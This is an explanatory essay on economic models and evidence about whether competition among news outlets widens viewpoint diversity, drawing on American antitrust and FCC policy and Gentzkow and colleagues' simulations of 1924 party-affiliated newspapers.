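# Does competition produce viewpoint diversity? Evidence from news markets and what it predicts for AI assistants

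## How competition could raise or lower viewpoint diversity

In economists' models, adding rival news outlets or owners to a market can either widen or narrow the range of political viewpoints that reaches the public, although judges and regulators in the United States have long assumed that more rivals bring more viewpoints. In some models, a second newspaper takes the political side that the first left open. In others, it copies the first, and a single owner of both papers would have offered more variety than the two rivals do. The outcome depends on observable conditions, such as how evenly an audience divides, whether outlets compete on price and how many outlets a market has room for.

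The question has come up again with AI assistants, which a few rival companies supply and which answer questions about politics, among other topics. News is an older market with a much longer record.

### The legal premise

The best-known statement of the premise comes from *Associated Press v. United States*, a 1945 U.S. Supreme Court case. The Associated Press (AP), a cooperative through which newspapers share reports, then had more than 1,200 member papers. Its bylaws forbade members to sell news to outsiders and let them obstruct the admission of competitors from their own cities. If a local rival opposed an applicant, the applicant had to win a majority vote of the members and pay a tenth of everything AP had collected from members in that field since 1900. For a new morning paper in New York, that was about $1.43 million.

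The government sued under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, and the Court held that the bylaws restrained trade. AP's side invoked freedom of the press in its defense. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the First Amendment instead supported applying the Act, because it assumes that the public's welfare depends on "the widest possible dissemination of information from diverse and antagonistic sources." Justice Felix Frankfurter, concurring, quoted the lower-court judge Learned Hand, who had written that right conclusions are more likely to come "out of a multitude of tongues" than from any authority's selection. Hand added that "we have staked upon it our all," though many people would always think this folly.

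Black called it an assumption, and the Court did not have to test it in this case. The trial court's finding that AP's refusal to serve outsiders had to some extent fostered the growth of other news agencies may complicate it. Opening AP to every paper would make newspapers easier to start, but it would also let more of them print the same AP reports.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American radio and television stations, limited how many stations one company may own on the assumption that more independent owners will tend to produce a wider array of viewpoints. In the FCC's *2002 Biennial Regulatory Review* (2003), the commissioners based this assumption on the fact that owners select what their outlets carry. They had asked for empirical proof of the link and received little. David Pritchard had compared ten pairs of a newspaper and a television station under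 common ownership during the last weeks of the 2000 presidential campaign, and found that the two outlets leaned the same way in five of the pairs. The FCC gave the study little weight because it had no comparison group of separately owned outlets.

Supporters of the limits cited research on 60 Senate campaigns, in which news pages favoured the candidates whom the same papers' editorial pages had endorsed. They also cited a study of newspaper companies that owned television stations while Congress was allocating spectrum for digital television. Companies that drew more than 20% of their revenue from television all editorialised for the allocation, and the rest all editorialised against it. Such findings suggest that owners shape content, but they do not establish that a market with many owners has a wider range of content than a market with few, since many owners may want the same thing.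 The FCC kept its premise "even without the benefit of conclusive empirical evidence." Ten economic studies that it later commissioned did not settle the matter either. The Congressional Research Service's *The FCC's 10 Commissioned Economic Research Studies on Media Ownership* noted that many of the statistical relationships disappeared under alternative specifications and that the rest showed correlation, not cause.

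The premise is now losing influence over policy. In its last completed review of the local rules, the FCC (2024) still listed viewpoint diversity as one of its aims. On 6 August 2026, the FCC (2026) voted two to one to repeal the national cap, which kept any one company's television stations from reaching more than 39% of American households. In a draft released in July, *Amendment of Section 73.3555(e) of the Commission’s Rules* (2026), the agency called the cap unnecessary for viewpoint diversity and cited its own 1984 conclusion that group ownership can increase such diversity. The dissenting commissioner, Gomez (2026), wrote that repeal undermines viewpoint diversity. The repeal takes effect on 11 January 2027 unless a court intervenes, and opponents have filed three appeals. On 17 December 2026, the FCC will vote on turning the local limits into a baseline that a broadcaster may exceed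 by showing a public benefit, according to *This Week at the FCC* (2026), a digest from the law firm Wilkinson Barker Knauer. Both sides want viewpoint diversity but disagree about whether common ownership harms it.

### Slant and diversity

Slant is the degree to which an outlet's wording and choice of facts favour one political side. *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) illustrates it with two newspaper stories about a rise in unemployment from 6.1% to 6.3%, neither of which contains anything false. One is headlined "Recession Fears Grow," gives the new rate without the old one and quotes a gloomy economist. The other is headlined "Turnaround in Sight," gives only the small increase and quotes a cheerful stock strategist.

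Researchers have no agreed neutral point from which to measure slant, so they measure it relative to other outlets. For example, *What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010) scored newspapers by how closely their phrases resembled those of congressional Republicans or Democrats. These scores can show that one paper is to the right of another, but not which of the two is fair.

Whether competition raises viewpoint diversity, the range of political positions in a market, depends on whether one counts the positions available or the ones people read. A town with a Republican and a Democratic newspaper has both positions available, but if every household takes only its own side's paper, no household reads both. Readers get the diversity available in a market only if they use more than one rival outlet, which economists call multi-homing. In *Competition and Ideological Diversity*, Gentzkow,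 Shapiro and Sinkinson (2014) measured both the share of households living in a market with a paper from each party and the share reading at least one of each.

The town in this example has diversity across outlets, because its papers take different positions. A newspaper that prints columnists from both parties has diversity within an outlet, so its readers can see different views without buying a second paper.

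A publisher who chooses a slant for profit has two possible motives. Catering means matching the audience's existing leanings, and differentiation means choosing a slant unlike a rival's to avoid competing for the same audience. In a Republican town with one Republican paper, catering would make a second paper Republican, while differentiation would make it Democratic. Catering is a demand-side cause of slant because it comes from the audience. Supply-side causes come from owners, staff, governments or production costs.

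Even a market that satisfies every customer may supply too little diversity. Gentzkow and colleagues give the example of a town where Democratic papers pursue scandals about Republican politicians and Republican papers pursue scandals about Democrats. A town with both kinds of paper is more likely to learn of any given scandal. Better-informed voters benefit their neighbours as well as themselves, but publishers can't charge for the benefit to neighbours.

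### Rivals who meet in the middle

The oldest model in this literature comes from *Stability in Competition* (1929), by the American economist Harold Hotelling. It places two sellers of the same good on a line. Customers are spread evenly along the line, and each prefers the nearer seller. Economists later used the line to represent political opinion from left to right. Suppose 100 readers are spread evenly over positions 0 to 100, and the price of a newspaper is fixed. If one newspaper stands at 50 and its rival at 70, the border between their readerships is at 60, and the rival gets 40 readers. If the rival moves to 52, it gets 49. It gains readers with every step toward the other newspaper, until both stand in the middle, each with half the readers, and offer the same viewpoint despite having different owners.

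This outcome requires exactly two papers, and readers at the ends of the line who keep buying however far away the papers move. It doesn't hold with three papers, because the one squeezed between the other two keeps almost no readers and does better by moving outside them.

This convergence also depends on the fixed price. Two papers at the same spot are interchangeable, so if they can set their own prices, each has reason to undercut the other. Mullainathan and Shleifer draw on a later version of the model, from 1979, in which sellers choose prices after choosing positions and a customer's cost rises with the square of the distance to the seller. In that version, the two sellers move as far apart as they can. Changing the assumption about price turns complete imitation into complete differentiation, which is a reason to ask whether the outlets in any real market compete on price.

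### When rivals duplicate the majority

In *Program Patterns and Preferences, and the Workability of Competition in Radio Broadcasting* (1952), the economist Peter Steiner studied American radio and replaced the line with separate groups of listeners, each wanting one kind of programme. He concluded, contrary to the legal premise, that rival stations may all carry the majority's programme in cases where a single owner of the same stations would have served the minority too.

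The same logic applies to a hypothetical town of 100 newspaper readers. Each reader reads one paper affiliated with their own party, or none if their party has no paper. Papers of the same party split that party's readers equally. Revenue depends only on the number of readers, and papers do not compete on price.

Suppose that 60 readers are Republicans and 40 are Democrats. The first paper goes Republican and gets 60 readers. A second paper would get 30 by duplicating it and 40 by going Democratic, so it differs from the first, and the town has both viewpoints. Now suppose that the split is 80 to 20. The second paper gets 40 readers by duplicating and only 20 by differing. It duplicates, and the choice stays the same for some time as further papers arrive:

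| Paper entering a town split 80 to 20 | Readers if it joins the Republican papers | Readers if it becomes the first Democratic paper |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 40 | 20 |
| Third | 26.7 | 20 |
| Fourth | 20 | 20 |
| Fifth | 16 | 20 |

The fourth paper would get the same number of readers either way, and the fifth would get more by serving the minority. In general, if the majority makes up a share *m* of readers, the *n*th paper serves the minority when *n* is larger than *m*/(1 − *m*). The second paper therefore serves the minority if the majority is less than two-thirds of readers, but if the majority is 90%, no paper does so until the tenth.

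By contrast, a single owner of two papers would make one Republican and one Democratic, whatever the split between the two groups of readers. A second Republican paper would only take readers from the owner's first, leaving the total at 80, while a Democratic paper would raise it to 100.

Common ownership widens the range of viewpoints only where something other than cost keeps the number of outlets small. If a paper needs 15 readers to cover its costs and anyone may start one, rivals will keep entering the 80-to-20 town until it has five Republican papers and one Democratic paper. A single owner would publish one of each, so the rivals spend three times as much to serve the same two groups. If a paper needs 25 readers, the Democrats get no paper under either arrangement. In radio, the industry Steiner studied, the limited supply of frequencies kept the number of outlets small. Newspapers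 face no such limit, so the case for a single owner is weaker for them.

The result also depends on the town's other simplifications, such as the assumption that two Republican papers would split Republican readers equally. If habit keeps most Republicans with the first paper, so that a newcomer could win fewer than a quarter of them, the newcomer does better by serving the 20 Democrats. Price competition also favors serving the Democrats. Two Republican papers that readers regard as identical would undercut each other until neither made a profit, so even a small minority would be a more attractive market.

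Steiner's conclusion depends most on the assumption that no reader accepts a second-best paper. If Democrats will read a Republican paper when they have no paper of their own, one Republican paper reaches all 100 readers, and a single owner has no reason to start another. Suppose instead that each paper in this town of 60 Republicans and 40 Democrats has a different owner. The second paper would get 50 readers by duplicating the first and 40 by serving Democrats, so it duplicates. A third would get 33 by duplicating and 40 by serving Democrats, so it serves Democrats. With room for three papers, competition therefore supplies a viewpoint that a single owner would not. Whether a merger widens or narrows the range of viewpoints can thus depend on how many people in the minority will accept the majority's news.

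Steiner also assumes an owner with no political aims. An owner who cares more about winning elections than attracting readers could run two Republican papers in either town, which is what worried the FCC.

### Readers who want their beliefs confirmed

Mullainathan and Shleifer worked out the price motive in full, starting from how readers feel about slant. Each reader in their model holds a belief *b* about some fact of public interest, such as the state of the economy. Each newspaper receives the same data *d*, adds a slant *s*, prints *d* + *s* and charges a price *P*. The reader's satisfaction is

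*U* = *ū* − χ*s*² − φ(*d* + *s* − *b*)² − *P*

where *ū* is the value of having news at all, χ measures how much the reader dislikes slant as such, and φ measures how much the reader dislikes news that contradicts the belief. If φ is zero, readers want plain information and get it, from one paper or from two; the second paper only lowers the price. If φ is positive, the slant that pleases a reader most is φ(*b* − *d*)/(χ + φ). The story then comes out as a weighted average of the facts and the reader's belief. With χ and φ equal, it falls halfway between them.

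When all readers share a belief, a newspaper with no competitor prints this halfway story and charges as much as readers will pay. Two competing newspapers print the same story and undercut each other until the price falls to zero, because the model has no production costs. Competition therefore lowers the price without changing the slant. Mullainathan and Shleifer suggest that this happens on subjects such as a nation's common view of a foreign country or of a disliked group.

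The market is different when readers disagree. If their beliefs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, χ and φ are equal, and the data are at zero, a single paper caters to the middle and reports 0, while two rivals report −0.75 and +0.75. Even the most extreme readers would prefer stories at −0.5 and +0.5, so each paper is more slanted than any of its readers wants.

Price competition drives the two papers outward. Each paper slants its news toward an imagined reader, and in this example the price each can charge equals the distance between the two imagined readers. If the papers slanted toward the most extreme real readers, at −1 and 1, each could charge 2. Instead they slant toward −1.5 and 1.5 and charge 3. A paper that moves outward loses some readers near the middle to its rival, but the higher price more than makes up for the loss until the distance reaches 3. If opinion is spread so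 widely that readers in the middle would stop buying, the papers stay closer together. A single owner of both papers would face no price competition between them. Mullainathan and Shleifer observe that this owner would still make the papers different, to suit readers' tastes, but would not slant them beyond the most extreme readers.

Available diversity therefore rises with competition, but a person who reads only one paper gets more slanted news than a lone paper would have supplied. Someone who reads both is the best informed. Papers in this model slant by leaving facts out. One drops facts that reflect badly on its side, and the other drops facts that reflect well on that side, so a reader who compares the two recovers the full set. This doesn't work when both papers lean the same way, because they then leave out much the same facts, and the reader of both learns no more than the less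 slanted paper contains. It also doesn't work when a paper invents facts. The benefit of competition thus depends heavily on multi-homing (reading more than one paper), which in the model only a hypothetical conscientious reader does.

The incentive to differ in viewpoint in order to charge more doesn't apply to broadcast television and many websites, which are free to their audiences. Advertising can provide a similar incentive. Newspapers operate in a two-sided market, selling to both readers and advertisers. An advertiser who has already reached a household through one paper pays less to reach it again through another, so papers with overlapping readerships drive down each other's advertising rates. Gentzkow and colleagues include this pressure in their model of newspapers in 1924 as a second reason for a paper to take the side its rival has not taken.

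### Slant as a way to seem accurate

Readers may get slanted news without wanting it. In *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro considered readers who care only about accuracy but cannot tell in advance which outlets are accurate. Such readers judge an outlet partly by how plausible its reports sound given what they already believe.

Suppose a reader thinks it 80% likely that a minister is honest and 50% likely that a certain newspaper is good, where a good paper always finds out the truth and a bad one is right half the time. By Bayes' rule, the reader's confidence that the paper is good rises to about 62% if it reports that the minister is honest and falls to about 29% if it reports that the minister is corrupt. A paper that is unsure of its facts and wants to keep its reputation therefore has a reason to report that the minister is honest. Readers with the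 opposite belief about the minister would reward the opposite report, so two outlets with different audiences can end up reporting different things even though every reader wants the truth.

The pressure eases when readers later learn the truth. If a court convicts the minister, a reader who remembers the report of corruption raises the paper's rating to 67%, and one who remembers the report of honesty knows that the paper is bad. Independent rivals help because each may expose the others' mistakes. In this model, competition reduces slant most on subjects where events soon show who was right, such as election results or the course of a battle, and does little on subjects such as the long-run effects of a tax cut. Readers would be better served by two accurate papers, but viewpoint diversity would fall because both would print the same story.

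### Outlets that a government wants to silence

Timothy Besley and Andrea Prat's *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (2006) examines a supply-side cause. In the model, a government with something to hide can pay outlets to keep quiet, either with money or with favours such as licences and friendly regulation. How much it must pay an outlet depends on what that outlet would earn by publishing the story.

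Suppose that a scandal brings 100 in extra revenue to an outlet that reports it alone. If the country has only one outlet, the government must pay it at least 100 to keep quiet. If there are five independent outlets, the government must pay each of them at least 100, or 500 in total, because any one of them could have the story to itself if the other four kept quiet. Each additional independent outlet raises the total, until suppression costs more than the government is willing to pay.

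The protection comes from the number of owners. The government could silence five stations under one proprietor for 100, because the proprietor can sell the scandal only once. Steiner's argument for common ownership is compatible with this argument against it, because a single owner may serve both Republicans and Democrats and still keep from both a story the government wants to bury.

In Besley and Prat's model, a government has to buy each outlet's silence separately, but threats may be an easier way to silence them. In November 2026 a federal judge barred the FCC from taking further action against ABC over the early renewal of its station licences, finding that the agency appeared to be retaliating for protected speech, as Wilkinson Barker Knauer reports. If punishing one broadcaster frightens the rest, having many owners offers less protection than the model implies.

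### What the models predict

The models' predictions differ for two events that occur in real markets: a rival enters, or one owner buys two rival outlets.

| Model | A rival arrives | One owner buys both outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Hotelling, fixed prices | The two outlets meet in the middle | No clear prediction, since total sales stay the same |
| Steiner | The rival copies the majority's outlet if the majority exceeds two-thirds, and otherwise serves the minority | The owner moves one outlet to the minority |
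| Mullainathan and Shleifer, shared beliefs | Same slant, lower price | Same slant, higher price |
| Mullainathan and Shleifer, divided beliefs | The outlets move apart, beyond their own readers | The outlets stay different but less extreme |
| Reputation | Slant falls where the truth soon comes out | Slant rises, because fewer independent outlets can expose an error |
| Capture | Suppressing a story costs the government more | Suppressing a story costs it less |

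Mergers offer the clearest test of Steiner's reasoning. If two stations carry similar programmes as rivals but different ones under a common owner, that supports it. If their programmes become more alike, the cause may be the owner's politics or the savings from producing one newscast for both stations, and his model includes neither. Estimates for American newspapers in 1924 suggest that the effect of common ownership varies by industry. Gentzkow and colleagues calculate that giving one owner the exclusive right to publish in a town would have reduced diversity.

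The effect of a new rival is harder to measure. Two papers in a Republican town may both be Republican because the second copied the first, or because both publishers were catering to the same readers. A researcher who doesn't account for the readers' politics will underestimate how strongly the papers try to differ.

Economists deal with such problems mainly in two ways. A difference-in-differences study compares how outlets changed after a merger, a sale or the entry of a competitor with how outlets without such an event changed over the same period. It needs a good comparison group, which Pritchard's ten pairs lacked. A counterfactual simulation uses a model with parameters estimated from data to compute what would have happened under other conditions, such as a different number of owners. It can cover events that never took place, but its accuracy depends on how well the model captures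 why publishers choose their slant.

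## Party-affiliated newspapers in American towns, 1924

In 1924, more than 300 American towns had at least two daily newspapers, and most of those papers had at some time declared for the Republican or the Democratic Party. There was no television and radio was new, so most residents got daily political news only from the papers sold in their town. Gentzkow and colleagues used these towns to study how publishers chose a party. They estimate that competition roughly doubled the number of towns with papers from both parties, but that very few households read both.

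### A press divided by party

In the nineteenth century, American officeholders supported loyal newspapers with printing contracts and patronage jobs, and the papers openly declared their loyalty. Annual directories listed each paper's party beside its price. A Nebraska page from 1900 lists four papers in Hebron, a town of about 1,500 people: two Republican, one Democratic and one Populist. Gentzkow and colleagues reproduce the page in slides on an earlier version of their study.

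By the 1920s commercial motives probably outweighed patronage, and publishers had long seen party as a way to distinguish their papers from competitors. The publisher James E. Scripps said in 1879 that there was "never a field for a second paper of precisely the same characteristics" as an existing one. He thought a Democratic paper could succeed beside a Republican one, and an afternoon paper beside a morning one. His brother E. W. Scripps ran a chain of nominally independent papers, so he could stress Republican ideas in towns where the established papers were Democratic, and Democratic ideas where Republicans were entrenched.

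A paper's declared party was a good guide to its content. Hirano and Snyder (2024), in *Measuring the Partisan Behavior of U.S. Newspapers, 1880 to 1980*, searched the digitised pages of 414 long-lived papers for phrases such as "Republican convention" and the Democratic equivalents. In the late 1880s, the Republican share of this coverage was 26 percentage points higher in Republican papers than in Democratic papers from the same state. By 1914–1920 the gap had shrunk to 15 points. Readers in a town with both parties' papers in 1924 therefore had a choice of viewpoints, but a narrower one than in the late 1880s.

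The two labels also don't capture differences between papers of the same party, which could be large on issues that split the party. Gentzkow and colleagues count a town with two Republican papers as having one viewpoint, even if the papers disagreed on those issues.

### What readers bought and what publishers chose

The study covers 1,910 markets, each with 3,000 to 100,000 residents and at least one weekly newspaper. Of these, 950 had at least one daily paper, including 338 that had more than one. The 950 markets had 1,338 dailies in total, of which 57% were Republican. Of the 338 markets with more than one daily, 183 (54%) had at least one from each party.

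By 1924, many papers had begun to call themselves independent. The same economists had found no matching change in content in earlier research, so they classified each paper by the party it had previously declared for and left out 178 papers that had never declared for either party. They also left out the largest cities, because New York alone had more than 100 newspapers, which differed far more from one another than papers in a typical town did. The results may not hold in such cities, where even a small minority could have supported a paper.

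To learn what readers wanted, the economists used auditors' records of newspaper sales in 12,188 small towns that had no daily of their own. A typical paper sold copies in many of these towns, so the economists could compare its sales in Republican and Democratic ones. The circulation of Republican papers relative to Democratic papers was 10% higher in towns where the Republican vote share was 10 percentage points higher. In a town with one paper from each party, adding a second Republican paper cut the first one's circulation relative to the Democratic paper by 4%.

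Publishers' choices followed the same pattern. Where the Republican vote share was 10 percentage points higher, a new paper was 23 points more likely to be Republican. Where the existing paper was Republican instead of Democratic, a new paper was 28 points less likely to be Republican. The existing paper's party mattered about as much as a 12-point difference in the vote. This effect disappears if the calculation leaves out the vote, because publishers in the same town catered to the same readers.

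These figures rest on the assumption that newspapers followed voters' politics, but newspapers might have shaped the vote instead. In earlier work, Gentzkow and colleagues found that the opening or closing of a partisan paper did not change the parties' vote shares on average. In the appendix to their study of 1924 newspapers, they also use the vote in the last election before each paper's founding to isolate voters' influence on papers, and the results barely change.

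The 28-point figure may partly reflect survival, since it comes from papers that still existed in 1924. The effect is only 14 points in a larger set of 3,179 papers, many of which had closed by then. The economists suggest that the larger set contains weaker incumbents, which newcomers would have had less reason to differ from. But papers that copied a competitor may also have failed more often, which would leave the survivors more different from one another than new papers had been. In that case, competition would still have produced diversity, partly by closing duplicates.

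### Comparing neighbouring markets

County votes measure readers' politics imperfectly, so even a calculation that includes them may understate how strongly publishers tried to differ. Gentzkow and colleagues therefore paired each market with another of similar size in the same state, 100 to 400 kilometres away. The paired markets were close enough to have similar politics but too far apart for their newspapers to compete.

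| Party of a market's first paper | Second paper in the same market is Republican | Second paper in the paired market is Republican |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 48% | 31% |
| Republican | 51% | 64% |

When the first paper in the original market is Republican, the second paper in the paired market is 33 percentage points more likely to be Republican. These two papers don't compete, so the economists attribute the gap to the politics that the two places share. Readers' politics should link the first and second papers within a single market at least as closely, yet the gap there is only 3 points. Something offsets at least 30 points of the expected similarity, most likely the second publisher's wish to differ from the first.

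The comparison assumes that only readers' politics makes affiliating with one party more profitable in both markets. This assumption could fail where one owner had papers in both, but few pairs had such an owner, and removing those pairs makes little difference. The full model also assumes that unmeasured political leanings are as similar across paired markets as votes are. The economists could not test this directly, but making the assumed similarity 25% stronger or weaker hardly changes their main results.

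### The model

The comparison between markets shows that publishers reacted to one another, but not how many towns would have had both parties' papers if they hadn't. To calculate that, Gentzkow and colleagues built a model in which decisions follow a fixed order:

1. Publishers decide in turn whether to start a paper.
2. Those who enter choose a party in turn, knowing the earlier choices and anticipating the later ones.
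3. All of them set subscription prices at the same time.
4. They set advertising rates, and advertisers decide where to advertise.
5. Each household buys any combination of papers, or none.

The economists solve the model backward from its last step, because a publisher choosing a party needs to know what prices, advertising and sales will follow.

A household's satisfaction with one paper, compared with having none, is

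*u* = *β* − 0.18*p* + *ε*

where *p* is the annual price in dollars and *ε* stands for the household's other reasons to like or dislike the paper. The estimate of *β* is 0.81 for a paper of the household's own party and −0.29 for one of the other party. Dividing the difference by 0.18 gives the value of a political match, about $6 a year, when a subscription cost around $5. A household that takes two papers gets less than the sum of their separate values. The loss is 0.56 if they belong to the same party and 0.30 if they don't, so papers of the same party are closer substitutes.

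Even so, many people would read the other side's paper. These estimates imply that a town's only paper, priced at $4.60, sells to about half of the households in its own party and a quarter of those in the other. This weakens the incentive to start a paper for the minority party. In an evenly split town where both papers charge $5.20, a second paper reaches 33% of households if it backs the other party and 31% if it backs the same party as the first. Once more than about 55% of households belong to the first paper's party, backing that same party is more profitable. In Steiner's simpler model, where nobody accepts the other party's paper, the threshold was two-thirds.

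Advertising, the other reason to differ, brought in about three times as much as circulation: $14.19 per subscriber per year, against $4.69. In the model, advertisers value reaching a household for the first time at $13.47 a year and each further time at $7.44. If *e* is the share of a paper's readers who take no other paper, its advertising revenue per copy is

*a* = 13.47*e* + 7.44(1 − *e*)

A paper that shares none of its readers earns $13.47 per copy, and one that shares a fifth of them earns $12.26. Papers of opposite parties share slightly fewer readers than papers of the same party, so they can charge advertisers more.

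The model also gives each publisher a private leaning toward one party, which may represent the owner's politics. In a sample of 109 chain newspapers with 31 owners, the owner's identity accounts for 52% of the variation in party affiliation that local votes and existing papers don't explain. The model assumes that publishers learn their leaning only after entering a market, which simplifies the calculation but rules out the possibility that a Republican owner seeks out a Republican town.

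Some of the numbers come from outside the main data. The economists could not reliably observe how readers responded to a price change, so they inferred it by assuming that papers without a competitor charged the most profitable price. They took the overlap in readership from 17 surveys between 1929 and 1969, mostly in large cities.

### How competition affected diversity

The economists could use the estimated model to vary the influences on publishers' choice of party one at a time, while keeping the number of papers in each market fixed.

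| Simulation | Markets with both parties' papers | Households living in such a market | Households reading both parties' papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 143 | 22% | 2.9% |
| Publishers ignore competitors | 68 | 11% | 1.4% |
| Publishers ignore local politics | 211 | 31% | 3.8% |
| Publishers ignore their own leanings | 110 | 18% | 2.4% |

The wish to differ from competitors increases the number of markets with papers from both parties by 75, while catering to local politics reduces it by 68. Owners' political leanings, a supply-side cause, add another 33, presumably because some owners published for the local minority when serving the majority would have been more profitable.

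The full model predicts 143 towns with papers from both parties, but there were actually 183. It predicts too few towns with more than one paper, 256 instead of 338. Among those towns, the predicted share with papers from both parties is 56%, close to the actual 54%.

The relative strength of the forces is less certain than their direction. In the earlier version presented in the slides, the number of markets with both parties' papers fell from 140 to 87 when publishers ignored competitors and rose to 208 when they ignored local politics. A summary of the 2012 draft from the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Competition and Ideological Diversity among Newspapers* (2012), rated the wish to differ as stronger. In every version, competition widened the range of viewpoints.

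Competition did much less to widen the range of views people read than the range available to them. In the simulation, only 2.9% of households read papers from both parties, and only about 13% did even in markets that had both. Most households read no daily. Those that did usually preferred their own party's paper and gained less from a second one. In a 1917–1919 survey of wage-earning and salaried families, 15% of households that read a daily read two or more, which also suggests that reading several papers was unusual. Most people could therefore learn only second-hand what the other party's paper had reported.

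Price was part of the reason. In another simulation, the economists kept the number of papers fixed but let a planner choose their parties and prices to maximise the total benefit to readers, publishers and advertisers. Subscriptions became almost free, and the share of households reading both parties' papers tripled to 9.1%, although the share living in a market with both rose only from 22% to 27%.

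### Owners, collusion and subsidies

Gentzkow and colleagues then simulated different rules for the newspaper business, this time allowing the number of papers to change.

| Arrangement | Markets with two or more papers | Markets with both parties' papers | Households reading both parties' papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition as in 1924 | 256 | 143 | 2.9% |
| One owner for all papers in a market | 126 | 62 | 1.1% |
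| Papers agree on subscription prices | 290 | 157 | 2.1% |
| Papers agree on advertising rates | 400 | 225 | 5.2% |
| Papers agree on both | 415 | 238 | 3.9% |
| Subsidy for second and later papers | 717 | 421 | 7.1% |
| Best subsidy per copy | 1,253 | 704 | 13.3% |

Under every arrangement, 49% to 59% of the markets with more than one paper have papers affiliated with both parties. The large differences in the table come mainly from how many towns can support a second paper. In towns of this size, a policy could therefore do more for diversity by making a second paper viable than by influencing which party it supported.

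This also explains why common ownership reduces diversity so much. A single owner with the exclusive right to publish in a town is less likely to start a second paper, because it would take some of its readers from the first. If the owner does publish two, Steiner's argument applies, and the owner has a stronger incentive to place them on opposite sides. The model offsets this incentive by assuming that an owner's political leaning affects all the owner's papers equally. If owners cared only about profit, more of the two-paper towns would have had papers from both parties. The size of the loss also depends on the version of the model. Under common ownership, 94 markets had both parties' papers in the earlier version, compared with 62 in the published one.

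Collusion on advertising rates works differently because newspapers sell to both readers and advertisers. Suppose a household reads two papers. An advertiser values reaching it through both at about $21 a year, but competing papers can each charge only for the $7.44 they add to the other, or about $15 in total. If they set rates jointly, they can collect the full $21. Each additional reader then brings in more advertising money, so papers lower their subscription prices to attract readers, from an average of $5.48 to $5.07 in markets with several papers. The extra revenue also allows more towns to support a second paper. Joint rates remove one reason to take the opposite side from a competitor, but the additional papers increase diversity overall. Advertisers' profit falls to zero.

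Collusion on subscription prices raises the average price to $7.53. A few more papers enter, so slightly more towns have both a Republican and a Democratic paper, but fewer households buy both.

Subsidies have the largest effects. The United States had subsidised newspapers through the post since 1792, when a four-page letter cost $1 to send 450 miles and a newspaper of the same size cost 1.5 cents. By 1924 the postal subsidy covered roughly 12% of the cost of producing and delivering each copy. The best subsidy in the simulation covers 49%, or $4 per copy per year. It roughly doubles the number of markets with any daily paper, from 951 to 1,883, and costs $5.63 per household. An alternative modelled on a Swedish policy pays only the second and later papers in a market. It achieves half the increase in markets with both parties' papers for just over a quarter of the cost.

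Under a joint operating agreement, newspapers set prices and advertising rates together but keep separate newsrooms. The first dates from 1933, and the Newspaper Preservation Act of 1970 exempted agreements involving a failing newspaper from antitrust law. The simulation probably overstates what such agreements could achieve, because it lets any papers in a market collude from the start, and the prospect of higher profits attracts new ones. The 1970 exemption would mainly keep existing papers open. The result also depends on the surveys of overlapping readership. If the overlap was 25% smaller than the economists assumed, joint agreements raise the share of households reading both parties' papers only from 2.4% to 2.5%.

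Few American towns still have two dailies that could sign such an agreement, and the last two agreements have now broken down. The *Detroit Free Press*, which in 1868 promoted itself as Michigan's only paper with a Democratic view of both state and national politics, entered one with the *Detroit News* in 1989. It expired on 28 December 2025, according to Metro Times' *USA TODAY Co. to acquire The Detroit News as ownership shifts*. The following month, the owner of the *Free Press* announced that it was buying the *News*, as MediaPost's *Vegas Crack-Up* reports. Detroit is moving from an agreement between two owners, which helped diversity in the simulations, to single ownership, which harmed it, although estimates for small towns in 1924 may not apply to a large city a century later.

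The Las Vegas *Sun* relied on its rival, the *Review-Journal*, to print and distribute it. In August 2025, a federal appeals court ruled that the papers' amended agreement was void because the attorney general had not approved it. The *Sun* had argued that ending the agreement would kill the paper, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2026, and the *Review-Journal* stopped printing the *Sun* in April (Hill 2026, *Why one Las Vegas newspaper just stopped printing its rival*). A federal judge has since refused to order printing to resume while the *Sun*'s antitrust suit continues (Editor and Publisher, *Ruling favors Sun on antitrust claims against Review Journal*). The *Sun* still has its own newsroom and website.

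## One-newspaper markets in the United States, 2005

The disputes in Detroit and Las Vegas came late in a long decline in newspaper competition. Chiang (2008), in *Politics, Competition, and the Media*, counted 59 American cities with more than one daily in 2000. By 2004, ten of those had just one. In most other places, the publisher of the only daily had no local rival to imitate or avoid when choosing a slant.

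Gentzkow and Shapiro scored the slant of several hundred papers in 2005, nearly every one the only paper in its market. A paper's slant followed the politics of its home market and had little measurable connection with its owner. Commentators summarized this as readers, not owners, driving slant. The study provides strong evidence about readers and weaker evidence about owners, but little about what happens when papers compete.

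### How the party press declined

The party press had been shrinking since the 1870s. In *The Rise of the Fourth Estate*, Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin (2006) followed the political dailies of 152 large cities from 1870 to 1920. Independent papers grew from 11% to 62% of these dailies, and from 26% to 73% of circulation. The 1920 figures include papers that called themselves independent-Republican or independent-Democratic, without which independents were 40% of dailies. Among cities that had a daily, the share with both a Democratic and a Republican one fell from 65% to 21% over the same period.

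The decline of party papers reduced the number of opposing voices, but also the number of papers that hid their own side's scandals. The three economists compared coverage of two scandals that embarrassed Republican administrations: Crédit Mobilier, a railway bribery affair that broke in 1872, and Teapot Dome, which concerned leases of federal oil reserves in the 1920s. In 1872 many Republican papers left out the early news, then printed it alongside attacks on the accusers. By the 1920s they had stopped printing such attacks, but at least three of the eight Republican papers in the sample printed nothing about the oil leases in the two weeks after the story broke. Most city residents could still read about the leases because independent papers had become common.

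Scholars disagree about why newspapers ended their party affiliations. Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin emphasise costs and market size. In their model, a story attracts *C* extra readers, each worth *a* in advertising and costing *c* to supply with a paper. The publisher prints the story unless the political reward for suppressing it exceeds the profit from those readers, *C*(*a* − *c*). Several changes raised this profit and so made suppression more expensive. After inflation, newsprint cost a fifth as much in 1910 as in 1870, and faster presses cut the capital cost per page by more than 90% between 1870 and 1890. Cities grew, and advertising rose from 50% of newspaper income in 1880 to 64% in 1910.

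James Hamilton had already found, in a 2004 study of the 50 largest cities, that independents had a larger share of circulation in bigger cities. In the larger dataset, population growth accounts for about 15 points of the 47-point rise in the independents' share. Costs, advertising and the number of competing papers all changed together, so the economists could not tell how much each contributed to the other 32 points or so.

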